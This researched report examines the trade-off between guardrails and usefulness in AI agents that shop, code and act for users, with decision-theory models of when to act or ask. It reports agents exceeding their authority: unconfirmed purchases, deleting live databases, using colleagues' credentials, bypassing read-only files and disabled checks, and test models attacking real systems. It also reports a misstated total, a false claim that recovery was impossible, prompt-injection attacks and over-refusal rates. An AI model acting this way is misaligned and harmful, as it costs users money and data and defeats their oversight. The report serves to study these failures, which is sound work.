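# The trade-off between guardrails and usefulness in AI agents that act for a user

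## What is an AI agent, and what limits can be put on it?

An AI agent is an AI model with tools that let it act as well as write. People use agents to order groceries, answer email, book travel, run code and change files. The companies that build agents and the people who use them both set limits, usually called guardrails, on what an agent may do. Guardrails prevent some harm, but they also stop or slow some of the work the user wanted the agent to do. Anyone who gives an agent a payment card therefore has to decide how much of that work to give up for protection.

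In February 2025, a guardrail failed in a small way while Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist, was testing Operator, an agent that OpenAI had released a month earlier to subscribers paying $200 a month. Operator had its own web browser, in which it read the screen and moved a cursor much as a person would. Fowler's Washington Post article *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025) describes how he gave Operator his address and told it to look for the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. To search, Operator needed him to log in to grocery delivery services. His accounts there held saved credit cards, which he did not think about at the time.

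Operator found eggs for $5.99 on a site called Mercato, where the minimum order was $20. Fowler told it that it could add more eggs to check the final price. This was the closest he came to telling it to shop, and he did not tell it to pay. Operator then switched to another service, Instacart, and Fowler walked away from his computer. A few minutes later, his credit card app alerted him to a purchase. Operator had ordered a dozen eggs for $13.19. A $7.99 delivery fee, $4 in service fees, a $3 priority fee, a $3 tip and 25 cents for a bag brought the total to $31.43. Operator told him about the order only afterwards, and gave the total as $19.68.

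OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety document released with the product, gives completing a purchase as an example of an action that the model should ask the user to confirm first. OpenAI told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. The company said it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations" and had begun work on stricter confirmation requirements and better detection of ambiguous situations. Nobody had attacked or tricked the system. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028*, an entry in a public catalogue of harms involving AI, classes the purchase as unintentional and files it under lack of capability or robustness.

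A language model by itself only produces output. In an agent, other software treats some of that output as requests, carries them out and returns the results to the model, which then produces the next request. Each request is called a tool call. In this case, Operator's tool was the browser, and its tool calls were clicks, scrolls and keystrokes. Nearly all of them were harmless, but the click that placed the order spent money. A guardrail for purchases has to distinguish that click from the others.

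A credential is anything that lets its holder act in someone's account, such as a password, a card number or a logged-in browser session. OpenAI's Operator gave Fowler control of the browser whenever a site required a password, and did not record what he typed. This protected his password but not his card, because once he had logged in, Operator could pay through the open session. Fowler had given Operator access so that it could look at prices, but that access also let it make purchases.

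### Limits in the model and limits outside it

Operator's confirmation rule depended on the model's own behaviour, and part of it was a written instruction. Willison (2025), in *ChatGPT Operator system prompt*, quotes OpenAI's standing instructions to the model, which the security researcher Johann Rehberger extracted. They told the model to ask for final confirmation before the last step of any task with outside effects, including purchases, but not before intermediate steps such as adding items to a cart. When OpenAI later moved Operator to a newer model, it also trained that model on extra safety data about when to confirm and when to refuse. This report calls both the instruction and the training a "trained limit", because the model may fail to follow either one.

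OpenAI tested the first version of Operator on 607 tasks across 20 categories of risky action, and the model asked the user for confirmation in an average of 92% of the cases that called for it. When OpenAI ran the model without safeguards on 100 typical tasks, the model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five included an email to the wrong person, a medication reminder with the wrong date and a wrong item in a food order. OpenAI estimated that confirmations cut the risk from such mistakes by roughly 90%.

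The newer model, released in May 2025, did better. OpenAI reported that it asked for confirmation in 94% of cases overall and in every financial transaction in the test set. The perfect score on purchases describes only the test set, and OpenAI had warned in its first system card, when discussing refusals, that scoring 100% in an evaluation does not guarantee the same result in real use. If the model fails to ask on an unfamiliar checkout page, a trained limit includes no second safeguard to stop the purchase.

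An enforced limit holds regardless of the model's output, because another system blocks the action. Operator also had some enforced limits. OpenAI's software blocked the browser from certain websites, and on others it applied "watch mode", which paused the agent when the user became inactive or left the page. The system card gives email services as an example of sites that need watch mode. Fowler was away from his computer when the Instacart order went through, so applying watch mode to grocery checkouts would probably have caught it, but would also have required every Operator user to stay active on the page during checkout.

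Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, makes a similar distinction for its own agents between supervising what an agent does and enforcing limits on what it can do. The company notes that any defence that works by probability will sometimes fail. Training can still help. In a guide to securing agents, Anthropic describes its models as built to resist malicious instructions hidden in the content they read, but it also recommends further layers of protection around them.

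Muse, the personal agent that Meta released in September 2026, is built around an enforced limit. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes how Muse proposes an action and a separate system called Sentinel allows it, blocks it or sends it to the user for approval. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), Sentinel runs on the same machine as Muse but is separated from it at the system level, and nothing Muse does reaches the internet without Sentinel's approval. Meta claims that Muse cannot override Sentinel, according to SiliconANGLE's coverage of the launch. If Operator had worked this way, the egg order would have gone to a second system before reaching Instacart.

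The second system, Sentinel, can also be wrong. Meta calls it an agent, so its verdicts bind Muse but are still judgements about what the user would want. In November 2026, PYMNTS's *Meta Staffers Say Muse AI Agent Made Unauthorized Booking* (2026) reported that Meta employees had complained that Muse took actions they had not requested, including a booking. Enforcement can require the model to follow a rule, but it is harder to write a rule that distinguishes wanted bookings from unwanted ones.

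### The kinds of limit

The simplest guardrail for a shopping agent is a cap on what it can spend in one purchase or over a period. Meta's Muse can pay through Link, a wallet from the payments company Stripe. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) explains that Link can issue a virtual card that works only for the purchase the user approved, so the agent never handles the real card number. The article also points out that a spending cap would not catch an order for the wrong shoe size at the right price.

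Lists of allowed tools or merchants limit where an agent can act and what it can do there. A Muse user, for example, can let the agent read email but not send it. A shopping agent might have access to only three named grocers.

A permission prompt holds an action until the user approves it. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes a range of settings for connected apps. Under the strictest, "Always ask", ChatGPT asks even before it reads anything. Under the least strict, "Allow all actions", supported actions need no further approval. In between, one setting lets the agent read freely but requires it to ask before making changes, and another lets it take low-risk actions without asking. OpenAI lists purchases as an example of actions that may need additional review.

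A permission prompt can be a trained limit or an enforced one. Operator relied on the model's training to produce the prompt, while in Muse, Sentinel controls whether it appears. The user may see much the same question either way, and even after a hundred correct prompts has no easy way to know which kind of limit produced them.

An automatic reviewer is a separate AI model that allows or blocks each action in the user's place. Sentinel does this for some actions and passes the rest on to the user.

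A sandbox is a closed computing environment that keeps an agent's actions from affecting anything outside it. Muse runs on a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) reserved for one person, which separates it from other people's agents and data. A sandbox suits an agent that writes code, since the code can stay inside until someone has reviewed it. It suits a shopping agent less well, because the agent has to send orders outside the sandbox to buy anything.

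Some limits, such as undo and refunds, apply after the agent has acted. Link covers lost or damaged goods and offers free returns on eligible Muse purchases, so buyers can send back some wrong orders at no charge. There is less reason to block an action beforehand if it is easy to reverse, as these purchases are, than if it is hard to reverse, like an email to the wrong person.

### Consumer agents in December 2026

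Operator was an expensive preview for enthusiasts. OpenAI merged it into a broader product in July 2025. The new product kept the browser and added a terminal for running code and connections to outside applications such as Google Drive, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). The agents of late 2026 also keep working when the user is away.

Muse is the agent with a published user count. Meta released it in the United States on 8 September 2026 and later in Canada and the United Kingdom. It can browse, fill in forms, send email, book travel and buy things, and it keeps working after the user closes the app. On 21 October Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told analysts that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up a Muse agent (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). A quarter of them, at least 2.5 million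 people, used it daily. Shopping was the most common use, and the average purchase was over $200. Meta had to ask Stripe to raise credit limits in the first week because spending exceeded both companies' expectations. GeekRadar reports that in the UK version each purchase needs its own approval, even when the shopper has already connected the store and saved a card.

OpenAI's equivalent is Dots, which its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) introduced on 29 September as always-on agents, each with its own cloud computer. The user gives each Dot a goal and the apps it needs, and defines what it can do unasked. PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Muse Rival Arrives Half-Baked* (2026) says Dots can work across more than 4,000 apps. At first they were open mainly to subscribers on more expensive plans. Forlini's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) reports that on 2 December OpenAI extended them to its $20-a-month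 subscribers and to the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. Depending on the accounts a user connects, a Dot can browse, send email and make purchases.

At this scale, even a small failure rate would affect many people. If 10 million people each had an agent make one purchase, and one purchase in a thousand went against the user's wishes, 10,000 people would have an unwanted order, as Fowler did. At Muse's average order value, those orders would total about $2 million. The one-in-a-thousand rate is an illustration, since neither company has reported such a rate for these products.

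### Two costs

This report judges every limit by harm and lost value. Harm is the damage done by actions that the limit should have stopped but didn't. In Fowler's case, the harm was $31.43, minus what the eggs were worth to him, and some alarm. Value is lost when a limit stops an action the user wanted, delays it, or hands it back for the user to do.

Operator's guardrails also made it less useful. When Fowler asked it to find him a cheaper internet plan, it stopped after thirty seconds for a login, and he counted this "constant pausing" among its biggest limitations. OpenAI had made Operator refuse banking transactions, and AARP's *Are You Ready to Let an AI Agent Shop for You?* notes that OpenAI trained Operator's successor, ChatGPT agent, to refuse bank transfers. A user who wants to pay rent by bank transfer therefore has to do it themselves, however routine the payment.

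Operator also refused many harmless requests. In the part of OpenAI's standard refusal test that measures this, it avoided needless refusals only 55% of the time, compared with 90% for GPT-4o, the general model OpenAI had built it on. OpenAI said it had tuned the first release to be especially cautious.

The harm guardrails fail to prevent is easier to see than the work they block or delay. An unwanted purchase leaves a charge on a card, and Fowler's also led to a newspaper column and a numbered entry in a database. An errand that the agent declined, or that waited three hours for someone to tap "allow", usually leaves no record outside the developer's own logs. Public evidence about guardrails therefore includes more about the harm they failed to prevent than about the work they blocked or delayed.

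## Why do limits reduce usefulness, and why does freedom increase danger?

If an agent always identified what the user wanted and chose the best available action, taking away one of its options could not improve the result. The user would get the second-best result if the agent would have chosen that option, and the same result otherwise. If A is the full set of actions, B is a smaller set inside it, and u(a) is the value of action a to the user, the highest u(a) in B can equal but never exceed the highest u(a) in A. For example, an agent restricted to three grocers does as well as an unrestricted one only in weeks when one of the three has the cheapest eggs.

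Real agents make mistakes, so each power also carries an expected loss. If a power gains the user g per use on average, and the agent has a probability p of misusing it and doing damage d, the power is worth g − p × d per use. Suppose permission to buy from any shop saves the user $2 an order, and one order in 200 goes wrong. If a bad order costs $100, the expected loss is 50 cents an order and the permission is worth giving. If a bad order costs $1,000, the expected loss is $5 and the user is better off withholding it.

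Now suppose the shop takes back the $1,000 order and refunds 90% of the price. The loss falls to $100 and the permission is worth giving again, although the agent makes mistakes as often as before. A bank transfer to a stranger or the deletion of the only copy of a file can't be partly reversed in this way. The expected loss can also understate the danger of a loss that the user could not survive. A small company may reasonably refuse a one-in-10,000 chance of losing all its customer records, even if the expected loss is smaller than the expected gain.

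The same powers that let an agent help its user also let it do damage, since an agent with a card that can pay for the right groceries can also pay for the wrong ones. *LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a dilemma for agents in general: an agent free to pursue its goal completes more tasks at greater risk, while "strict constraints ensure safety at the cost of performance".

### Long tasks

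Longer tasks make the conflict worse. If an agent errs on 0.1% of its steps and the errors are independent, its chance of making at least one error is about 1% over ten steps and 63% over 1,000. To bring the chance over 1,000 steps down to 1%, the agent would have to err only about once in 100,000 steps, a hundredfold improvement. In practice, most errors do no lasting harm, and they are not independent, because an agent that misreads a task tends to misread it repeatedly. Still, an error rate that seems negligible for one purchase can be serious over a day's work.

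The user could approve every step the agent takes, but at ten seconds each, 1,000 approvals would take about 2.8 hours, which may be longer than doing the task themselves would have taken. The user may also read later requests less carefully.

Automatic checks can also interrupt long tasks, because even a low error rate adds up over many actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automatic reviewer for Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a test on employees' real work. At that rate, an agent taking 1,000 harmless actions would be wrongly blocked about four times. If each block ended the session, fewer than 2% of such sessions would finish. Anthropic therefore gives the agent a reason for the refusal and lets it try another way, so a mistaken block usually requires only one retry.

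### Four causes of harmful action

The probability p in the calculation combines several kinds of failure. Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might do something dangerous, with examples from an internal log of agents' misbehaviour.

The first is overeager action, in which the agent understands the goal but takes a step towards it that the user would not have approved. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a code project). The agent began deleting branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. In another case, a check failed before a software release, and the agent retried the release with the check turned off. An agent also uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster.

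An agent makes an honest mistake when it misjudges what an action will affect. It may assume that a shared resource is a test copy, or that someone else's work is its own. One log entry describes a mistake that borders on overeagerness. A user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the running job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to a colleague.

In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a file or web page, and the agent follows them instead of the user's request. A shopping agent is exposed to this whenever it reads a product page that a stranger wrote.

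Finally, a misaligned model might pursue a goal of its own. When Anthropic described the reviewer, it said it was not yet seeing this in practice. Its later investigation of several break-ins, described below, made this category harder to separate from the others.

A clearer request from the user can reduce an agent's overeager actions and honest mistakes, but it does little against an attacker. Anthropic points out that blocking the action works whatever the cause. However, a block can also prevent legitimate work that requires the same kind of action.

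### When initiative oversteps authority

In another entry in Anthropic's log, an agent hit a login error partway through a task and, instead of asking the user, began searching configuration files for other credentials. If it had found one intended for the task, the user might have been pleased that the work was finished, but with one intended for something else, it would have used access that nobody had given it. The search is the same in both cases, and the agent may have no information about what each credential was meant for.

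*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) measured this behaviour using 100 real coding sessions, each cut off midway. Three recent models (DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra and Kimi K3) took over as the agent, while another AI model played the user and steered the session towards a temptation.

In one scenario, the agent's own credential stopped working while a colleague's was in a nearby file. Depending on the model, the agent used the colleague's credential in 1 to 6 of 100 sessions. These figures probably understate how often the agent would use the credential once it found it, since in some sessions it never came across it. In a second scenario, the user only asked questions, but the models still changed files in 6 to 31 sessions.

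The third scenario asked for a feature that required editing a read-only file. The models got around the protection in 87 to 94 sessions out of 100. A file may be read-only by accident, and a user who wants the feature may well want the obstacle removed, so Lim and Neo repeated the test with a written project rule against editing such files. Two of the models stopped entirely, but Kimi K3 still broke the rule in 13 sessions. Moonshot, which develops Kimi K3, had reported that the model was excessively proactive and suggested training on long tasks as a cause. If so, the training that taught the model to persist through difficult work also led it to break explicit rules.

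*SNARE* (2026) reports overeager actions in 19.51% of its harmless test tasks. The rate in ordinary use is probably lower, because its developers built the scenarios to provoke such actions, but no published figure gives that rate.

### Three cases of damage

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app by describing it to an agent from the coding company Replit. After nine days the agent deleted the live database, which according to SaaStr held records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes and given eleven warnings in capital letters, but no software enforced these written instructions. The agent could also reach live data because Replit then used one database for both testing and the published app.

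The agent then told Lemkin that recovery was impossible, but he recovered the data himself (Fortune, 2025). Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced separate databases for testing and live use. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can edit the test database but not the live one, though for most apps it can view live data through a read-only copy.

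A similar deletion followed in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, describes how a Cursor coding agent was doing routine work in a test environment when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, which erased the live database in about nine seconds. When asked about it afterwards, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. A model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence, but if this one is accurate, the deletion was both an overeager action and an honest mistake.

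Several limits were missing at once. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* describes the incident from the perspective of Railway, which hosted the database. The agent had found an access token on the user's machine that covered the whole account, much more than the agent's work required. Users who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the route the agent used deleted it immediately. Railway restored the data from backups and extended the 48-hour delay to that route. Jeremy Crane, the founder of PocketOS, told ABC News that he would still use AI every day.

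The third case happened in Anthropic's own safety tests. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. Each test required the model to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed.

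The test network's isolation failed, and there were few other safeguards to back it up. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that the instructions set no bounds on where the model could search and that real-time monitoring would have helped to expose the problem sooner. Anthropic had also switched off the safeguards that stop its released models from carrying out cyberattacks, because it wanted to measure what the models could do. This was another form of the trade-off, since the safeguards that would have prevented the harm would also have spoiled the measurement.

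Repairs also interrupted testing and training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and some higher-risk training for several weeks, while it added further layers of protection. In its September assessment, Anthropic said it believed that isolating the tests from the internet as intended would have prevented all four incidents. But models can sometimes escape a sealed test environment. Anthropic had begun its review because OpenAI disclosed that its own models had done so through a previously unknown flaw.

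In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because the models had reasoned that everything they encountered was part of a simulation. In September it withdrew its strong claims about what the models had believed and identified two faults: "biased reasoning", in which a model read the evidence in whatever way justified continuing, and "recklessness", a willingness to risk harm to finish the task. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that Mythos 5 was on the real internet, the model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous.

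Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned task and no attempt at concealment. The incidents therefore do not fit its earlier description of a misaligned model with a goal of its own, but "honest mistake" is too generous for Mythos 5. Unlike a closed network connection, a limit that depends on how a model interprets its situation is weakest when a misinterpretation would help it finish the task.

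### Is the trade-off real?

Some researchers reject the idea that safety and usefulness conflict. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), a design for controlling companies' agents, argues that the two "are not opposed along the operationally relevant range". No regulated company will deploy an agent without constraints, so such an agent's abilities are of no use to it. A limit that rules out catastrophe therefore makes the agent more useful by making it acceptable. Likewise, a $50 cap makes an agent more useful to a shopper who would give it a capped card but never an unlimited one.

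This is a good argument for having some limits, but it compares a limited agent with no agent at all. Once the agent is at work, each further limit has to add enough safety to justify the usefulness it removes. The shopper who is content with a $50 cap may gain little from lowering it to $20, and would lose every order between $20 and $50. The paper accepts that an overly strict policy reduces usefulness, and even with the defence it cites as support, the agent completed 77% of test tasks, compared with 84% without it.

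A stronger objection is that a limit can help with the task itself. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) tested rules enforced by ordinary software. When a rule blocked an action, the agent could use the feedback to try a safer one, and often completed the task. Wan and colleagues found that a written instruction to put safety before the task reduced unsafe behaviour in all four of the older models they tested. Helpfulness scores rose for three and stayed level for the fourth.

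These results are compatible with the argument about the agent that never errs, because the agents in the tests did err. Blocking an action can help such agents by preventing a mistake that would have spoiled the work. But not every limit helps. Wan and colleagues also tested a method adapted from defences against malicious prompts, and it lowered helpfulness in every model.

### The frontier

Each available combination of model and limits can be plotted as a point on a chart, with safety on one axis and usefulness on the other. There is no reason to choose a point if another is better on one measure and at least as good on the other. The points that remain after excluding these form a Pareto frontier. A developer whose agent is on the frontier can gain safety only by giving up usefulness, or the reverse, while one whose agent is inside it can improve both.

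*DreamGuard* (2026) introduces an automatic guardrail of the same name and compares it with six others and with no guardrail. The test used 48 unsafe cases and 52 harmless ones. The table converts the reported percentages into numbers of cases.

| Guardrail | Safe results in 48 unsafe cases | Useful results in 52 harmless cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 49 |
| AgentDoG-1.5 | 15 | 47 |
| SafePred | 20 | 35 |
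| GuardAgent | 24 | 40 |
| PolicyGuard | 24 | 42 |
| TRACES | 27 | 47 |
| TS-Guard | 32 | 47 |
| DreamGuard | 35 | 47 |

Only the top and bottom rows are on the frontier. Adding DreamGuard lost two useful results and gained 26 safe ones. SafePred lost 14 useful results and gained only 11 safe ones, so a developer using it could improve both usefulness and safety by switching to DreamGuard. The test is small, and DreamGuard's own developers ran it, so DreamGuard's first place is less certain than the wide differences among the guardrails.

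A developer can also trade safety against usefulness by adjusting a single guardrail. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) describes a method that gives an agent a risk budget. With all four models tested, a larger budget made the agent more useful by letting more harmless steps through, but it also let through more dangerous ones. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that autonomy is a design decision separate from ability, so a developer can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every action.

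Better models can ease the trade-off. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is unsure how well the simulation predicts real behaviour. If the improvement is real, a user could give a newer model the same freedom at less risk, though 30% is still far too high for the model to run without other limits.

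The software around the model can matter just as much. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the same models inside four coding agents on 500 harmless tasks. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code, in a permissive setup, and in 1.1% inside OpenHands, which asks before continuing. Across models, OpenHands also completed more tasks, 74.8% compared with 69.9% for Claude Code. The two products differ in other ways, and the overstepping rate for OpenHands leaves out runs that timed out, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of asking. It does suggest that the permissive setup could be made much safer without becoming less useful.

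Some limits barely reduce an agent's usefulness. Railway's 48-hour delay hardly affects a customer who means to delete something, but it gives everyone else two days to notice a mistake. Replit's separate databases leave the agent free to experiment on test data. A user can state what the agent may touch in a sentence or two. On 76 paired tasks in Claude Code, Qu and colleagues found that models overstepped in 0% to 3.9% of runs when the request included such a statement, and in 15.8% to 21.1% when it did not. The benefit was much smaller in a broader set of tasks, where the difference for one model fell from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6. A written boundary takes so little effort that it is worth including anyway, but Lemkin's eleven warnings are a reason not to rely on one to protect a live database.

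## When should an agent act, ask first or do nothing?

Even an agent that stays within its limits has to guess what its user wants. Once Operator had found eggs on Instacart, it could order them, ask Fowler first, or do nothing. The best choice depended on how likely he was to want the order and how much a wrong guess would hurt him.

One way to choose between acting, asking and doing nothing goes back to LookOut, a 1990s Microsoft research project that worked inside the email program Outlook. Eric Horvitz described it in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). LookOut read each message a person opened and estimated the probability that they would want to schedule something. If the probability was high, it opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. If it was middling, LookOut asked first, and if it was low, it did nothing.

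LookOut never became a product, but Mutlu's course slides, *AI as Design Material*, describe the same three choices in current software. Google Maps, for example, may reroute a driver around a closed road without asking, ask whether to take a faster route, or only show the traffic.

### The threshold for acting

Horvitz starts with the agent's two choices, acting and not acting. The user either wants the action or does not, which makes four possible outcomes. Each outcome has a value to the user, called its utility. In Horvitz's notation, A means the agent acts, G means the user has the goal the action serves, and ¬ means "not".

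| | User wants the action | User does not want it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts | u(A,G) | u(A,¬G) |
| Agent does not act | u(¬A,G) | u(¬A,¬G) |

The letter p, which stood for the chance of misuse in the earlier calculation, now stands for the probability that the user wants the action, given what the agent has seen. The expected utility of each choice is the average of its two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

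Acting: p × u(A,G) + (1 − p) × u(A,¬G)

Not acting: p × u(¬A,G) + (1 − p) × u(¬A,¬G)

At some probability, which Horvitz calls p*, the two are equal. Two differences make it easier to find. Let b be the gain from acting when the user wants the action, u(A,G) − u(¬A,G). Let c be the loss from acting when the user does not, u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G). Setting the two expected utilities equal and collecting terms gives p × b = (1 − p) × c, and therefore:

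p* = c / (b + c)

The agent should act when p, the probability that the action is right, is above the threshold p*, and hold back when it is below. The threshold depends only on the ratio of c, the loss from a wrong action, to b, the gain from a right one. If the loss equals the gain, p* is 0.5, and if the loss is 99 times the gain, p* is 0.99.

The threshold also depends on the user's situation. An unwanted interruption does more harm when the user is concentrating on other work, so c increases and the threshold rises. If the user is in a hurry, they lose more when the agent fails to help, which increases b and lowers the threshold.

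### A $40 order

Suppose a shopping agent is considering a $40 order. Placing it saves the user $10 worth of effort if they want it and loses them $40 if they don't. The benefit b is 10 and the loss c is 40, so the threshold p* is 40/50, or 0.8. An agent that is 75% sure should not place the order, even though the user probably wants it, because ordering would lose the user $2.50 on average.

Horvitz then adds asking as a third choice. A question is usually better than an unwanted action, but worse than a wanted action taken straight away, because the user has to stop and answer. Suppose that answering costs the user $1 of attention and that they always answer correctly. In dollars, the choices are worth:

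- Do nothing: 0
- Ask: 10p − 1
- Act: 10p − 40(1 − p)

Asking is better than doing nothing when the expected benefit, 10p, exceeds the $1 cost of the question, or when p is above 0.1. Acting is better than asking when the expected loss from an unwanted order, 40(1 − p), is less than that $1, or when p is above 0.975. Between those two values of p, the agent should ask. At 90% certainty, for example, acting gains the user $5 on average and asking gains $8.

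When returns are cheap, the agent should ask over a smaller range of p. If the user can send back a wrong order for $5, the expected loss falls below $1 once p rises above 0.8, so the agent should then order without asking.

The range in which asking is best shrinks much further if the user is inattentive. If the user approves every order they want but catches only 13.6% of those they don't, the other 86.4% of unwanted orders go through, and asking is worth 10p − 34.56(1 − p) − 1. Asking is then the best option only when p is between about 0.80 and 0.82, with doing nothing better below that range and acting better above it. The 13.6% figure comes from a study of coding, so for shopping it is only an illustration.

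| Situation | Do nothing | Ask | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent cannot ask | below 0.8 | – | above 0.8 |
| User always answers correctly | below 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.975 | above 0.975 |
| Same user, wrong order costs $5 to return | below 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.8 | above 0.8 |
| User catches 13.6% of unwanted orders, no returns | below 0.80 | 0.80 to 0.82 | above 0.82 |

Asking the inattentive user hardly helps, even in the narrow range where it is still the best choice. When p is 0.8, a question to the perfect user is worth $7, while a question to the inattentive one is worth about 9 cents. If the user caught fewer than 12.5% of unwanted orders, a $1 question would never be the best choice.

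Most of the loss from a user's inattention is in usefulness. When p is 0.5, the agent should ask an attentive user, who gains $4 on average. If the user is inattentive, the agent should do nothing, and the user gains nothing.

Horvitz also recommended that an agent do less when it is unsure. If LookOut could not identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and let the user continue from there. A shopping agent can likewise fill the cart and stop before payment, as in the instructions that Willison quoted, because the user can quickly remove a wrong item.

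### What the calculation leaves out

LookOut used a text classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) to estimate p. A language model usually acts or asks without stating a probability, and its choice can depend on details unrelated to what the user wants. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on the same 48 decisions in five equivalent formats, such as a menu, a shorter menu and an open question. How often a model chose to act varied between formats by 4.2 percentage points for the most consistent model, Claude Opus 4.8, and by 52.5 points for the least consistent, GPT-OSS-20B.

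Errors in p cost the most when they put the agent's estimate on the wrong side of a threshold. If p is really 0.9 but the agent in the example estimates it at 0.98, the agent orders when it should have asked, which costs an attentive user $3 on average.

An attacker can cause such an error on purpose by hiding a line in a product page that says the user has already approved the premium version. The line makes the agent more confident that the user wants that version, whether or not they do. Newer models resist most of these attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model withstood 99.79% of hidden-instruction attacks in an internal automated test, up from 96.23%. But attackers can keep trying, and if each attempt independently had the remaining 0.21% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeded would be about 88%. A developer may therefore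 want the agent to ask before every large purchase, however confident it is.

The calculation also counts only gains and losses to the user. An email to the wrong address might slightly embarrass its sender but expose someone else's medical details. When OpenAI decided which of Operator's actions needed safeguards, it considered possible harm to other people as well as to the user. Asking the user protects other people only if the user considers their interests.

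Models may also give little weight to other people. In Pochampally's test, the rate at which models acted fell by at most 16.7 percentage points when others would see the result, compared with 78.3 to 100 points when the user had not asked for the action. This is only indirect evidence, because an action can be visible to others without harming them.

Some questions also disrupt the user more than others. The first of the day might take a few seconds of attention, while the twentieth might interrupt a meeting. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of coding tasks, warns that excess questions can take up a user's effort without improving the result. The irrelevant answers can also cancel out what the agent learns from the useful ones.

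When p is 0.9, asking an attentive user is not worthwhile if a question costs more than $4. If a question costs $1, asking is not worthwhile when the user catches fewer than a quarter of unwanted orders. If frequent questions make users more annoyed and less careful, each question reduces the value of the next, and an agent that decides whether to ask each question separately will ask too many.

### How well models judge when to ask

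OpenAI's January 2025 tests of Operator measured only part of this judgement. On average, the model asked in 92% of the cases where it should have. This measure, called recall, doesn't penalise needless questions, so a model that asked before every click would score 100%.

OpenAI's estimate that confirmations cut the risk from mistakes by about 90% also depends on how many mistakes users catch. If mistakes are spread evenly over the cases and the model asks in 92% of them, users would have to catch about 98% of the mistakes they are asked about to reach that figure. With the inattentive user in the example, confirmations would cut the risk by 12.5%.

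Scores on such tests have changed little since. In its July 2026 system card for the GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI reported 93% to 94% for confirmations in general and 98% to 100% for financial transactions. ChatGPT agent had scored 91% and 100% a year earlier. The tests may differ, and OpenAI said the 91% was too low because many of the recorded failures were errors in the test.

OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 a written policy on when to ask. Pochampally's main test instead left that decision to the model. Each of its 156 short scenarios contains a user's instruction, some context and one proposed action. The model chooses whether to act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse.

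Many scenarios come in pairs that differ in one feature. In one pair, the user tells the agent to clean up generated files in a Downloads folder. The proposed action either moves a thumbnail image to the trash, where the user can recover it for 30 days, or deletes it permanently. Across such pairs, models acted less often when the action was irreversible, by 16.7 to 63.3 points depending on the model. This is consistent with Horvitz's formula, in which a larger c raises the threshold.

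Three computer science students judged the same scenarios. Individual models acted in 20% to 59% of the cases in which most of the students would have held back, and held back in 19% to 29% of the cases in which most would have acted. The students are a rough standard, since all three agreed on only 79 of the 156 scenarios, but the results suggest that models both ask too little and stop too often.

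Pochampally then gave the models 48 of the scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools, and all ten asked less often than when they had judged a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which had agreed with the students most, asked in 47.5% of its judgements but in only 4.2% of its attempts at the tasks. The cause is unclear because the tasks differed from the judgements in several ways. For instance, the models had to work out the action themselves, and the instructions didn't mention permission. Even so, a developer who tests an agent only by showing it proposed purchases could badly overestimate how often it will ask before making a real one.

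Asking too little can also make an agent useless. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) introduced three to five gaps or contradictions into each of 300 coding and database tasks. One task required a count of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The model could question a simulated colleague, who supplied a missing fact only when asked about it. The researchers chose tasks that models could almost never complete by guessing.

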